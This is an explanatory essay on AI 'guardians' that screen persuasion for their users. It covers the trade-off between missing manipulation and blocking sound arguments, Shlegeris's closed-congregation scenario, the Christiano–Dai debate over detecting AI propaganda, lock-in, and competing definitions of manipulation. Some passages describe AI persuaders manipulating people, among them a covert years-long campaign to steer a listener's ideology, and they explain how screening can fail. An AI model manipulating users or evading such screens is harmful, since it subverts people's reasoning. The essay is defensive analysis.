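# Telling defence against AI manipulation from refusal of legitimate persuasion

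## When an AI is asked to keep influence out

AI assistants can filter what reaches their users. People may come to want this as a defence, because AI makes it easy to produce persuasive material and tailor it to a single reader. Suppose a user tells an assistant to let nothing through that might change their mind about religion or politics. The user may want the assistant to protect their reasoning from tricks, forgeries and pressure, or to protect their conclusions from any challenge, including sound arguments.

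An assistant asked to keep influence out could protect the user's reasoning or the user's conclusions. Both approaches often lead to the same action. For example, both would block a forged video that discredits the user's church. But suppose a devout user receives a careful, accurately sourced essay against a doctrine of that church and, on the same day, a series of invented miracle reports that someone's AI wrote to deepen the user's devotion. An assistant that protects the user's reasoning would deliver the essay and block the reports, while one that protects the user's conclusions would block the essay and have no reason to block the reports. The wording of the request does not settle which approach the user wanted, and quite possibly the user has never considered it.

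A *persuader* is a human or AI that tries to change the user's beliefs, values or choices. *Rational persuasion* is influence by reasons and evidence that the person can weigh. *Manipulation* is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, though philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. A *guardian* is an AI system that works for the user and screens, flags or comments on attempts to influence them.

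### Missed manipulation and blocked arguments

A *missed manipulation* is manipulative influence that a guardian lets through, and a *blocked argument* is a good argument or sound evidence that it keeps out or discredits with an undeserved warning.

| | Guardian lets the message through | Guardian stops or discredits the message |
|---|---|---|
| **Message is manipulative** | Missed manipulation | Correct defence |
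| **Message is a good argument or sound evidence** | Correct delivery | Blocked argument |

A guardian has to infer manipulation from signs such as emotional language, urgency, flattery or close tailoring to the reader, and honest persuaders produce these signs too. A doctor who begs a frightened patient to have an operation speaks urgently and emotionally, and tailors the plea to that patient. Suppose the guardian combines the signs into a suspicion score *s* and stops every message that scores above a threshold *t*. The rate of missed manipulation is the share of manipulative messages with *s* ≤ *t*, and the rate of blocked arguments is the share of good arguments with *s* > *t*. Lowering *t* never increases missed manipulation and never reduces blocked arguments. Wherever the scores of manipulative and honest messages overlap, it reduces the first error and increases the second.

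In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 messages are manipulative and the other 950 contain good arguments or sound evidence. A guardian that stops 90% of the manipulative messages and 10% of the good ones misses 5 manipulative messages and blocks 95 good ones. If its owner makes it stricter, so that it stops 98% of the manipulative messages and 30% of the good ones, it misses 1 and blocks 285. For a guardian of given skill, reducing one error increases the other, though a guardian that was better at telling the two kinds of message apart could reduce both. The request in the opening example, taken literally, doesn't require the guardian to tell them apart. A guardian that stops everything likely to change the user's mind blocks both the manipulation and the good arguments that would have changed it.

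Users are also more likely to discover one error than the other. Fraud victims often find out, but someone whose guardian stopped a good argument sees no sign that it existed. Complaints from users will therefore tend to push designers towards strictness.

### A congregation that keeps its faith

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has described a future in which many people choose the strict setting and keep it. He assumes that the world avoids several more familiar disasters. Neither AI systems nor a small group of people using them seizes power. Societies share the new wealth widely enough that nobody has to work and most people can afford AI assistants. Governments keep something like present norms, neither forcing every AI to expose its users to diverse views nor permitting closed information environments without limit.

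In this world contact with outsiders becomes more dangerous. Culture changes faster because AI systems can try out provocative ideas and new forms of media far more quickly than human writers can. Culture also splinters, because a small community no longer depends on its few talented writers to hold its members' attention. Targeted manipulation spreads from very rich targets to everyone. Talented people can already profit by studying a billionaire and working out how to extract money from them, and once AI labour is cheap enough, compiling a dossier on anybody becomes profitable. Shlegeris grants that parents who want to shield their children from this will be right to find it frightening.

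AI makes it easier for parents to isolate their children. A parent who today has to vet each book and find a substitute curriculum could ask an AI for thousands of engaging novels that reflect the family's values, or for a superb calculus tutor who never mentions evolution. An AI could also read every message a child receives. Isolated children would suffer less too, because children from closed communities now suffer mainly from lacking the credentials and contacts that lead to jobs, and in this world they would not need jobs.

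Shlegeris then imagines a pastor who asks an AI what more contact with AI will mean for his congregation. The AI replies that members who deliberately use AI to defend their faith will grow more faithful, and those who do not will lose it. The pastor asks for advice, and the AI suggests content filters, a youth curriculum designed to inoculate against doubt, and monitoring systems. Part of the congregation follows the advice and still holds its faith a very long time later. The AI in this story answers truthfully and helps the person who asked, and nothing it does looks like misbehaviour.

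Something similar to the pastor's toolkit, but milder, exists. The Lucy Institute's *Researcher shows how AI can personalize learning for homeschooling families* describes Homeroom, a platform where parents write stories for their children's ethics education, build curricula around family heritage, and work with a trusted circle of fellow homeschoolers. The parents who tried it took a trust-but-verify attitude to the AI. Homeroom makes the scenario's tailored materials plausible, but it doesn't show that parents would go on to seal their children off, and the curricula it helps them write also follow age-appropriate educational standards.

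### Whether people would choose to reflect

Many of Shlegeris's friends are more hopeful. They think people would not choose closed communities in reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they fit together. In their view, someone who considered all the arguments would want their beliefs to follow reasons, and would give up young-earth creationism after seeing the geological evidence. They expect that, given enough time, most people would arrive at something like secular liberalism or at least stay open to changing their minds.

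Shlegeris answers that most people, when forced to choose between a belief at the core of their identity and a principle such as "believe what you would believe if you were smarter and better informed", keep the belief. In his example, if a superintelligent AI tells a devout Christian that the faith is unfounded, the Christian stops using the AI, perhaps switching to an equally capable competitor that says otherwise. He accuses the optimists of the typical mind fallacy, saying that they have built their lives around following arguments and assume that others would do the same given the chance.

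*Convergence and Compromise*, a paper from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, imagines someone called Alice who wants to help the poor and believes that doing so is best. One version of Alice would keep helping the poor even if she learned that something else was better, while another would change course, because she is motivated at least partly by doing whatever is best. Only the second Alice has a reason to let unwelcome arguments past her AI guardian. Shlegeris in effect assumes that, on matters of identity, most people are like the first.

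Shlegeris bases his prediction that people will decline to start reflecting on a judgement of human psychology and offers no measurements. It has some support in ordinary politics, where people who treat a party as part of who they are tend to resist deliberating with the other side. But avoiding an argument with an opponent is a much smaller step than ordering a machine to prevent all such arguments for life. The optimists' position has its own gap, since it concerns what people would conclude *if* they reflected fully, not whether they will. Both claims could be true, in which case a strict guardian would prevent the reflection that the optimists' conclusion depends on.

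Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives a separate reason to doubt the stronger version of the optimism, on which everyone ends up with roughly the same views. It treats present moral agreement as weak evidence of future agreement. People with very different ultimate goals can all value health, wealth and autonomy today, because these are useful for almost any goal. That agreement could vanish once technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals directly. If so, people might stay divided even if they all reflected diligently, and a guardian could not treat that division as a sign that someone had manipulated its user.

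One reader objected to the scenario on the grounds that the rules AI companies publish for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, arguably require objectivity and so would stop an AI from shielding a user completely from influence. Shlegeris replied that it is far from obvious that companies should decide how much reflection and outside contact their customers need. Customers might also buy a more compliant AI elsewhere, so enforcing the rule could mean banning the alternatives, which he finds illiberal. Even with such rules, then, somebody still has to decide which requests for protection an AI should refuse.

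### Screening without a closed circle

A guardian might be able to keep dangerous material out while leaving the user in contact with the wider world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended this possibility in an exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI and philosophy. Christiano had written a story about a future economy that AI systems run and humans no longer understand. Dai asked what stopped the people in it from going collectively insane under AI-made propaganda. Christiano replied that most of them would never encounter adversarial content. Dai asked how they could avoid it without cutting off everyone except trusted people and AIs.

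Christiano's answer combined several protections. People would ignore messages from strangers, and a persuader could not force anyone to look at information. Senders would put down deposits or accept legal liability for harm, so that they would be penalised for a failed attack even if the victim noticed late. Automated systems would read most messages first and tell the recipient what effect the sender intended. None of these protections requires a fixed list of trusted parties. He compared the problem to computer security and thought it was not especially hard in principle, though possibly too hard for civilisation in practice. He also expected the people who were easiest to manipulate to lose their influence over the future for a while.

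Christiano's main argument is that a guardian can detect manipulation if it is as capable as the persuader. To pick the message most likely to mislead from many candidates, the persuader must be able to predict how each would affect the recipient, and the guardian can make the same prediction and raise the alarm. In his simple model, *X* is the judgement a user would reach after ideal deliberation, *X′* is the judgement the user actually reaches, and *X″* is the guardian's best estimate of *X* after seeing *X′*. An attacker sends a message to distort *X′* and thereby shift *X″*. If the guardian knows everything the attacker knows, including who sent the message, the attacker cannot push *X″* in any direction it can predict, because the guardian can predict the same push and correct for it. The guardian also recognises that *X′* is now weaker evidence about *X*.

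The derivation is sound, but it protects only the guardian's estimate and does not reverse the attacker's influence on the user. It also assumes an ideal deliberation, which Christiano acknowledged nobody has defined.

Dai raised the case where this matters most, an AI that holds what looks like an ordinary conversation about morality, perhaps over years, and chooses each remark to lead the listener to one ideology. Its errors are philosophical, and neither the listener nor the guardian can detect them without knowing which kinds of philosophical reasoning lead to truth. Christiano interpreted the attack as a persuader thinking of several natural remarks and always picking the one that most favours the desired conclusion. A guardian could notice, after a few rounds, that the errors all favour the same conclusion. But he conceded that it might fail to distinguish a suspicious pattern from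 one that good reasons would produce, when the right answer depends on things that other people know and the guardian does not.

A guardian AI has to predict whether a message will change the user's mind and judge whether it would do so for reasons the user should accept. The prediction alone isn't enough, because good arguments also change minds predictably. Being as clever as the persuader doesn't give the guardian a standard for judging those reasons.

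Dai feared that guardians would use a cruder standard, modelling what each acquaintance would normally say and treating departures as a sign that an AI attack had compromised the speaker. If Dai then honestly changed his mind and wanted to tell Christiano, his own AI might warn him that speaking up would raise his risk of being blocked. Moral progress would depend on the filters' predictions of what people would say. People would also struggle to repair the filters together, because an offer to improve one would look like an attempt to corrupt it. Christiano said he had in mind a different design that examines the message's effects instead of the speaker's loyalty, though he accepted that the two would look much alike in Dai's case.

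For arguments about values, Christiano fell back on postponement. People could tell their AIs not to treat untrusted material as evidence about what is good, rely on carefully chosen material, and leave the large moral questions until the dangerous period had passed. He was unsure whether people would suspend such arguments or keep having them and tell their AIs not to interfere. His answer to Dai's question is therefore fairly convincing for fraud, threats and false statements, but on religion and politics, the subjects of the opening request, his remedy comes close to the closed circle it was meant to avoid.

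### How long a filter could hold

Closed communities have never kept outside influence out for good, because children grow up and meet other people, and the elders who set the rules die. Shlegeris's scenario removes both limits by combining the perfect filter with biological immortality, so the same elders could still be in charge a thousand years later. He also thinks it plausible that only people alive at the time of the AI transition will have the vote, which would make such communities a lasting political bloc.

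William MacAskill gives similar reasons in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) for thinking that choices made this century could shape the very long run. People may become able to edit their own beliefs, and a religious zealot might choose a certainty that no evidence could shake. Some choices would prevent their own reversal, such as a preference for obeying a certain teacher combined with a preference for keeping that preference. A guardian that protects conclusions has a similar but weaker effect. Its owner can switch it off at any time, but would need a reason to do so, and the guardian blocks such reasons. An AI that did exactly what each user asked could lock in many people's current opinions this way without anyone having planned it.

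Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the technical case for such persistence in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They call a feature of the future locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out has fallen sharply. Artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would let an institution store detailed values digitally and correct copying errors almost completely. Values might still drift as the institution's AI systems learned new things. A sufficiently conservative institution could respond by keeping unsettling inputs away from those systems and, in the extreme, by halting philosophy. They argue that, with enough support from the world's economic and military powers, the institution could pursue its values for at least millions of years.

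The three claim that this is feasible, but they leave open whether many people would want it and concede that they cannot exclude every source of drift. The institution they describe is also dominant and able to suppress rivals, unlike a homeschooling community with good filters. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that a single AI-backed power would take over, and adds that even a dominant civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Scattered communities would have to survive competition much sooner, unless the rest of society chose to protect them. It is therefore easier to defend a forecast that opinion will stay fixed for a few centuries than for millions of years, and a few centuries would be long enough to matter to the people born into it.

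Stability can also be useful, however. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that a good institution might resist all change except through processes its members endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A guardian that protected its user's reasoning would similarly resist manipulation while remaining open to argument. Building one requires a definition of manipulation.

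## What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers wrote little about everyday manipulation until fairly recently. Most of them try to define it by how the influence works. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) gives an example that shows how much a definition has to cover. Irving has tried to persuade Tonya with reasons to do what he wants, and failed. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement, or let her know that he will sulk if she refuses. People ordinarily call all of these manipulation. They would not call it manipulation to dress up for a job interview, even though a good suit is poor evidence of what the candidate is like on other days.

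A guardian would repeat any mistakes in the definition of manipulation its designers gave it. It would miss some manipulation if the definition left out guilt trips, and it would probably block legitimate arguments if the definition was broad enough to include wearing a suit to an interview.

### Bypassing reason

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues against what he takes to be the dominant view, that manipulators must bypass or subvert the rational capacities of the people they influence. Influence bypasses reason when it changes a person's belief or choice without engaging their capacity to weigh reasons. The clearest example is an imaginary subliminal message that makes people drink Coke without considering whether they want one. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly has nothing like this power.

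Taken literally, the definition excludes nearly everything on Irving's list, because Tonya notices the guilt or the threatened sulk and thinks about it before deciding. It also includes influence that isn't manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that people often accept the word of a source they trust without conscious deliberation, and that they sensibly choose a familiar option when familiarity is a sign of quality. He concludes that the criterion both includes and excludes too many cases to identify manipulation reliably, and that designers would struggle to turn it into a working test.

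Defenders of the view that manipulation bypasses reason can say instead that it subverts reason, and Gorin considers several versions of this claim. The case of Dr Rasmussin counts against one version, on which manipulators produce mental states that stop a person from reasoning properly, as officials do when they frighten the public before proposing a security law. Dr Rasmussin's ninety-year-old patient insists on an expensive treatment that he thinks futile and doesn't intend to provide. He could tell her that 90% of patients survive it, but instead he tells her that 10% do not, and she turns it down. He uses a bias she already had, without inducing panic or compulsion.

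Under a broader version, which covers the case of Dr Rasmussin, manipulators stop a person's reason from serving that person's own ends. Gorin offers a counterexample in which James stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques, who has long believed that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. James presents him with the most powerful arguments for atheism he can find. Jacques reflects on them calmly, accepts them and kills himself. His reasoning worked as it should, given what he already believed.

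Gorin's last cases avoid the objection that James exploited Jacques's mistaken belief that a godless life is worthless. In one, a speaker plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months. To prepare for it, he gives the listener sensible advice, sound arguments and true claims that are easy to check. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks the speaker was manipulating the listener all along, using only good reasons.

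That verdict rests on intuition, and a critic could say that the speaker only prepared to manipulate someone but never did. If Gorin is right, however, one message can be both manipulative and a sound argument, so the two kinds of message that a guardian has to sort overlap. A guardian that somehow learned of the speaker's plan should presumably still deliver the arguments and add a warning about the speaker.

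The philosopher Neil Levy challenges the bypassing view using examples that its defenders thought supported it. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, such as by setting a new default, without removing any alternative. Supporters and critics of nudging both tend to assume that nudges bypass reasoning. Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* that a well-designed nudge gives people reasons. A default or a choice of wording often works as an implicit recommendation, and following recommendations is rational. He discusses an experiment in which 54% of lung specialists said they would order a scan for a patient, but only 29% cancelled the scan when they learned that it had already been ordered. The experimenters attributed this to an irrational attachment to the status quo. Levy replies that a colleague's decision is evidence about what the patient needs.

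Levy's argument fits Dr Rasmussin's case fairly well, since the doctor's wording conveyed a sincere recommendation. Yet he still seems to have manipulated his patient, because his reason was partly that someone younger could use the treatment, which she is unlikely to have accepted. This limits what Levy's argument can prove. Levy grants that badly chosen defaults can threaten autonomy by giving people bad reasons, so the dispute shifts from whether a person reasoned to whether the reasons were good.

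Levy also defends what he calls nudges to reason, which make people more responsive to genuine evidence. *Nudges in a post-truth world* considers choosing a source for evidence so that the audience won't recoil from it. Critics can object that evidence has the same weight whoever reports it, so the choice of source must work on something other than reason. Geoff Keeling argued that nudges to reason fail to respect autonomy, and Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, answered that at most some uses of them might threaten it. A guardian would be choosing a source in a similar way if it passed on an unwelcome article in the version by a writer its user trusts.

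Massimo Renzo offers a definition meant to avoid most of these problems. In his view, manipulators exploit a person's reasoning to make the person respond badly to their own reasons, either by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for a wrong reason. This keeps the plausible idea that manipulation works against reason, without claiming that the manipulated person isn't reasoning. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, philosophers recognise many kinds of reasons (moral, prudential, subjective, objective), and the definition is hard to assess without knowing which ones count.

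### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation as hidden influence, the covert subversion of another person's power to decide. Influence is hidden if the target is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Gaslighting, which means making someone distrust their own judgement, fits the definition well because it works only while the victim does not recognise it.

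Open emotional appeals do not fit the idea that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person wants. Klenk borrows the case of an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Buyers may recognise the trick and still warm to the house. He also mentions websites that make cancelling a subscription so tedious that people give up, even though they notice the obstruction.

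Advertising is harder to classify. Someone looking at a picture of the Marlboro man knows that a company wants to sell cigarettes, but may not notice themselves linking the cowboy's vitality with a product that causes lung cancer. The psychological mechanism could therefore be called hidden even though the advertisement was not. By that standard, a good lecture could also be manipulative, because people rarely know in detail how anything persuades them. Klenk observes that if the hidden element is instead the way the message was produced, all unlabelled AI-written text would be manipulative, however sound its content.

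Requiring that the persuader exploit a weakness helps separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion. A sound AI-written explanation exploits nothing, and most of the unconscious shortcuts people rely on every day involve no exploitation either. But whether a shortcut is a weakness depends on the setting. Trusting a familiar name serves a shopper well in some markets and badly in others, so a guardian would have to know which kind of market the user was in.

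Other defenders apply the secrecy requirement to the persuader's intentions. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield holds that they use methods that make their intentions deniable. Both proposals fit Iago, who ruins Othello while posing as his friend, but neither fits the teenager who wants a phone.

Klenk adds a moral objection. If manipulation has to be hidden, exposing it ends it, so the obvious remedy is to train potential victims to spot it, even though regulators should be restraining the manipulators instead. The definition would also be suspiciously convenient for a guardian, because a label naming the technique would make every manipulative message harmless. But the buyers in the sweet-smelling house already have all the information such a label could give them.

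### Trickery and mistakes

In 1996 Noggle proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. Iago is again the example, since he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and a wild jealousy.

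This definition distinguishes manipulative emotional appeals from legitimate ones, which the bypassing view struggles to do. A doctor who frightens a patient about a dangerous tumour is not manipulating them, because fear suits a real danger, but a salesman who arouses the same fear over a harmless mole is manipulating his customer.

In Noggle's account, the ideals are the manipulator's own. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) treats it as the most significant influencer-centered account. On this view, a sincere conspiracy theorist who terrifies his readers is not manipulating them, although a fraudster who sends out the same text is. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, which would count the conspiracy theorist as manipulative. Without some further condition on the speaker's state of mind, it would also count a doctor who passes on an honest medical error.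 A guardian applying the objective standard would also have to know the truth about whatever the message discussed, and on religion or politics it would be enforcing its own opinions.

The definition also covers plain lies, since a lie induces a false belief. Some writers keep lying and manipulation apart. Sapir Handelman, for instance, places manipulation between rational persuasion, outright lying and coercion. The definition's omissions are more serious. It misses nagging, charm and peer pressure when they induce no faulty state. Gorin objects that people also manipulate others to benefit them, aiming at behaviour the manipulator believes is right. Klenk, who argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that the trickery account fails where it matters most, points to influence without a trickster. A shop owner might let software test many versions of a web page and install whichever sells the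 most. If that version contains a deceptive button, the page is manipulative although nobody meant to trick customers.

In a 2025 book, Noggle answers the problem of nagging and peer pressure with the Mistake Account. He now says that manipulators work by inducing mistakes of any kind. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, while pressure induces akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that pressure works through akrasia, and ordinary cases give him some support. A parent who buys the phone after a month of nagging may have reasonably concluded that peace in the house is worth the price. Klenk points out that the Mistake Account doesn't cover the shop owner either, because it still requires someone to intend the mistake.

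### Pressure short of coercion

The parent's case suggests starting from pressure, as Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King did in their 1986 history of informed consent. They describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is best but takes it to stay on good terms with him. The doctor has neither persuaded nor forced her, and Faden, Beauchamp and King count such cases as manipulation. According to Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, pressure becomes coercion rather than manipulation when the incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist.

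Iago puts Othello under no such pressure, so the definition cannot cover all manipulation. Most of its supporters accept this and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. It is more doubtful that all non-coercive pressure is manipulative. Suppose a man keeps offering good arguments to someone who has every right to decide alone and has asked him to stop. He is a nuisance, and a user might well want a guardian to keep him away, but he is not a manipulator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses a similar case against Marcia Baron's suggestion that manipulativeness is a vice of influencing others too much.

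Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that pressure becomes manipulative when the persuader aims it at a weakness he thinks will leave the target unable to resist. On this view, persistent arguing is not manipulative unless the arguer is counting on the other person's exhaustion. Rudinow's full definition covers deception as well as playing on a weakness, and several later philosophers have adopted something like it.

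A definition that joins several criteria with "or" covers many more cases, and AI safety researchers have found this attractive because a broader definition seems safer. Klenk objects that the combined definition includes every case that any of its parts wrongly counts as manipulation. It also puts problems that need different remedies under one name. For example, a disclaimer might defeat hidden influence but do nothing about influence that wears people down.

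### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's preferred definition, influence is manipulative when it aims at some goal and the persuader did not choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the target. A fraudster who has an AI write a plea for money in the name of the target's child doesn't care whether the message reveals any reason to pay, and would have used anything else that worked.

Under this definition, the shop owner's web page is also manipulative, because it was chosen on sales figures alone. Klenk allows "goal" and "choice" to refer to a system's function, so a recommender that selects videos to hold attention can manipulate viewers even if it has no intentions. Philosophers who think manipulation requires intention have to say that such systems manipulate only in a looser sense. The definition also agrees with Gorin that the man preparing his lie was manipulative, since he chose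 sound arguments for the trust they would win.

But this kind of indifference is very common. The candidate chose the good suit to make an impression, and people do many other things to be liked for similar reasons. Klenk admits that all generative AI might be manipulative, because a system that predicts text may be indifferent to truth and to reasons, whatever it writes. He thinks that conclusion would be unhelpful because it would erase the difference between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

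A case from Gorin may also be a counterexample, in the other direction. A doctor words the options so that a severely depressed patient makes the decision that fits her own considered judgement. Gorin classes this as manipulation, though not as wrong, yet the doctor is far from indifferent to the patient's reasons. Klenk could reply that the wording gets her to act on those reasons without revealing them to her, and it is not obvious who is right.

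To make the definition usable, he suggests comparing a system's actual output with what it would have produced for this user if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A difference would be a sign of indifference. He offers this as an initial idea, and it depends on an account of what revealing reasons involves, which he says still needs work.

### Definitions in use

AI developers and lawmakers have defined manipulation even though philosophers still disagree about what it is. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, divides persuasive AI output into two kinds. Rationally persuasive output is likely to change or reinforce what users believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is likely to do so by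 exploiting biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of users' decision-making.

The definition of manipulative output does not mention intention, so it covers the shop owner's software. Its final condition excludes harmless uses of heuristics, but applying it requires some measure of decision quality. The two definitions can both apply to the same sentence, as when Dr Rasmussin used the 10%, a relevant fact, to exploit a bias. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the division is hard to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same conversation.

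European lawmakers wrote a narrower test. The 2023 draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote would ban AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, if several conditions hold:

- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
- They do this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
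- The person consequently takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

The ban became Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act. The drafters accepted either an objective or an effect, which reduced the need to prove what a company intended, but they used the word "manipulative" without settling any of the disputes above. The harm condition makes the test unsuitable as a guardian's only standard. An AI that used tricks to talk someone out of a religion over several years might cause no harm that a court would recognise, but that person would still have wanted protection.

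Such gaps may be acceptable in a law. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who proposed a right against manipulation in 2025, doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one is enough for the forms that governments should regulate. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation has necessary and sufficient conditions. He thinks influences resemble the clear cases of manipulation more or less closely, with no sharp boundary between manipulation and other kinds of influence.

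### One charity appeal under five definitions

Suppose a charity emails a user to ask for money. The email contains a photograph of a starving child and the true statistic that one in five young children in a drought-stricken district is acutely malnourished.

If manipulation means bypassing reason, the statistic is fine and the photograph is doubtful. Klenk mentions a charity's guilt trip as a standard example of bypassing, since it works on the emotions. But pictures of the damage smoking does are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell people nothing new, and the reader may learn from this photograph what "acutely malnourished" means. The verdict depends on whether pity can be part of weighing reasons. Anyone who denies that it can must also condemn much ordinary moral argument, including the Golden Rule when it involves imagining oneself in another's place.

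The appeal seems innocent if manipulation means hidden influence, because the reader can see the photograph and knows that the charity wants a donation. But if the charity chose a picture of an infant because its data showed that this reader had recently had a baby, the influence is hidden and arguably exploits a weakness, even though the email is the same.

The appeal also involves no trickery as long as the photograph is what it seems to be, because pity is a fitting response to a starving child. It would involve trickery if the picture came from a different famine, or if the layout led readers to believe that their money would feed this particular child. On Noggle's earlier version, it would also involve trickery if the fundraiser privately thought the charity useless.

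The plain appeal puts little pressure on readers, though some will feel guilty if they delete it. A line telling them to be ashamed of their last restaurant meal would add pressure, as would a list of neighbours who had already given.

Under Klenk's definition, whether the charity manipulates the reader depends on why it chose the photograph. One fundraiser picks it because the number alone fails to convey what is happening. Another tests forty pictures and keeps the one that raises the most money. They may well end up with the same picture, but only the second has manipulated the reader. Klenk's proposed comparison would not detect the manipulation, since a charity that aimed only to reveal reasons would have sent an identical email.

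### What a guardian could observe

A guardian can use the text of a message, evidence about the persuader's intentions, and the message's effect on the user. The definitions of manipulation differ in how much they rely on each.

| Definition | What settles the question | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Whether the user weighed any reasons | Effect on the user |
| Hidden influence | What the user knows or could easily find out, and whether the persuader exploits a weakness | Text, the user's knowledge, the persuader's data |
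| Trickery | Whether the persuader means to induce a faulty belief, emotion or desire | Intent, with factual claims in the text as clues |
| Pressure | What refusing costs, and whether the pressure targets a weakness | Mostly text |
| Indifference | Why the persuader, or the system, chose this means | Intent or function |

Text is the easiest evidence to obtain, because the guardian has it before the user reads anything. The guardian could check the charity's statistic, trace the photograph and notice the line about the restaurant meal. But Klenk doubts that a program could classify manipulation reliably from wording alone. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" can belong to a guilt trip or to a fair complaint. Software that detects emotional language or other techniques would at best find clues to manipulation.

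Some evidence of a persuader's intentions exists outside the message. If the charity sent different photographs to different people, guardians could discover this by comparing the messages they received, and a company might disclose what it had trained its system to maximise. Such evidence would not be conclusive, and a persuader with something to hide would reveal as little of it as possible.

A guardian that knows its user well might be better able to judge a message's effects. It could see that the user donated within seconds, or ask the next morning whether the donation still seemed right. This information arrives after the user has read the message, so it is more useful for reversing a decision than for preventing one.

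Since the guardian won't always know which definition is correct, it might do better to respond to particular features of a message than to judge whether the message is manipulative. Anne Barnhill recommends a similar approach for applied ethics generally: identify the feature that provoked the charge, and ask whether that sort of influence is objectionable. A false claim needs a correction, the guardian can disclose concealed targeting, and a day's delay may be enough to counter pressure. Klenk counts the need for several remedies as a disadvantage, because regulators would like a single rule, but a guardian can offer several fairly easily. It could deliver the charity's email with a note that the sender chose the picture using data about the user's family, and leave the decision to the user.

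The note would still not show whether the user ought to be moved by the picture. Good arguments change minds too, so the guardian has to compare the effect it observes with a baseline, such as what the user would conclude with full information and enough time. The philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes roughly this standard.

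## The user's consent and what the user would endorse on reflection

A simpler standard than Tarsney's depends only on what the user agreed to, so it requires no prediction of what the user would conclude. Someone who has freely told a guardian to block every argument against their religion seems to have little reason to complain when the guardian obeys.

### A filter the user chose

Written out in full, the argument from consent has four premises:

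1. The user chose the filter freely, while competent and adequately informed.
2. Doing to a person what they have freely agreed to does not violate their autonomy.
3. The filter blocks only what the user agreed it should block.
4. The user has not withdrawn the agreement by the time the filter acts.

The filter therefore does not violate the user's autonomy. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

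The first premise doesn't hold for the children in Shlegeris's congregation, because their parents chose for them. It also doesn't hold for an adult who was manipulated into installing the filter. A sect could use guilt and flattery to get recruits to install one, then cite their consent to justify everything the filter blocks.

The second premise has at least one well-known exception. In a passage that Andrew Sneddon quotes, John Stuart Mill denied that people may sell themselves into slavery, because the seller gives up the liberty that justified letting him decide for himself. Gerald Dworkin drew on this to argue for refusing such contracts, because they destroy a person's liberty to make future choices. Someone who uses a filter with an off switch keeps that liberty, but Mill's objection would have some force against a filter that its owner could never switch off.

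### Ulysses and the Sirens

Ulysses is the usual precedent for defying one's own later wishes. Circe warns him that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. When he hears the song and begs, they tie him tighter.

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2026), Krzysztof Pelc, a professor of international relations, says he asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. There are reasons to trust the earlier Ulysses besides his having spoken first. The song clouds the later one's judgement, its effect wears off once the ship has passed, and both before and after the song he would rather sail on.

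In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, lectures he gave in 1982, the economist Thomas Schelling described the general case, in which a person knows they will choose differently when the time comes and would rule out that change of mind now if they could. His examples include panic, stage fright and spending binges. A believer who expects the essay to destroy their faith fits the description. But people tend to look back on a binge as a lapse, whereas someone convinced by an essay usually thinks they have learned something.

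Ulysses hears the Sirens' song, but the ropes stop him from acting on it. Only the crew, who have to row, have their ears blocked with wax. A guardian that worked like the ropes would deliver the essay and delay any drastic step, such as resigning from the church that same night. The guardian in the opening request instead treats the user like the crew and withholds the essay.

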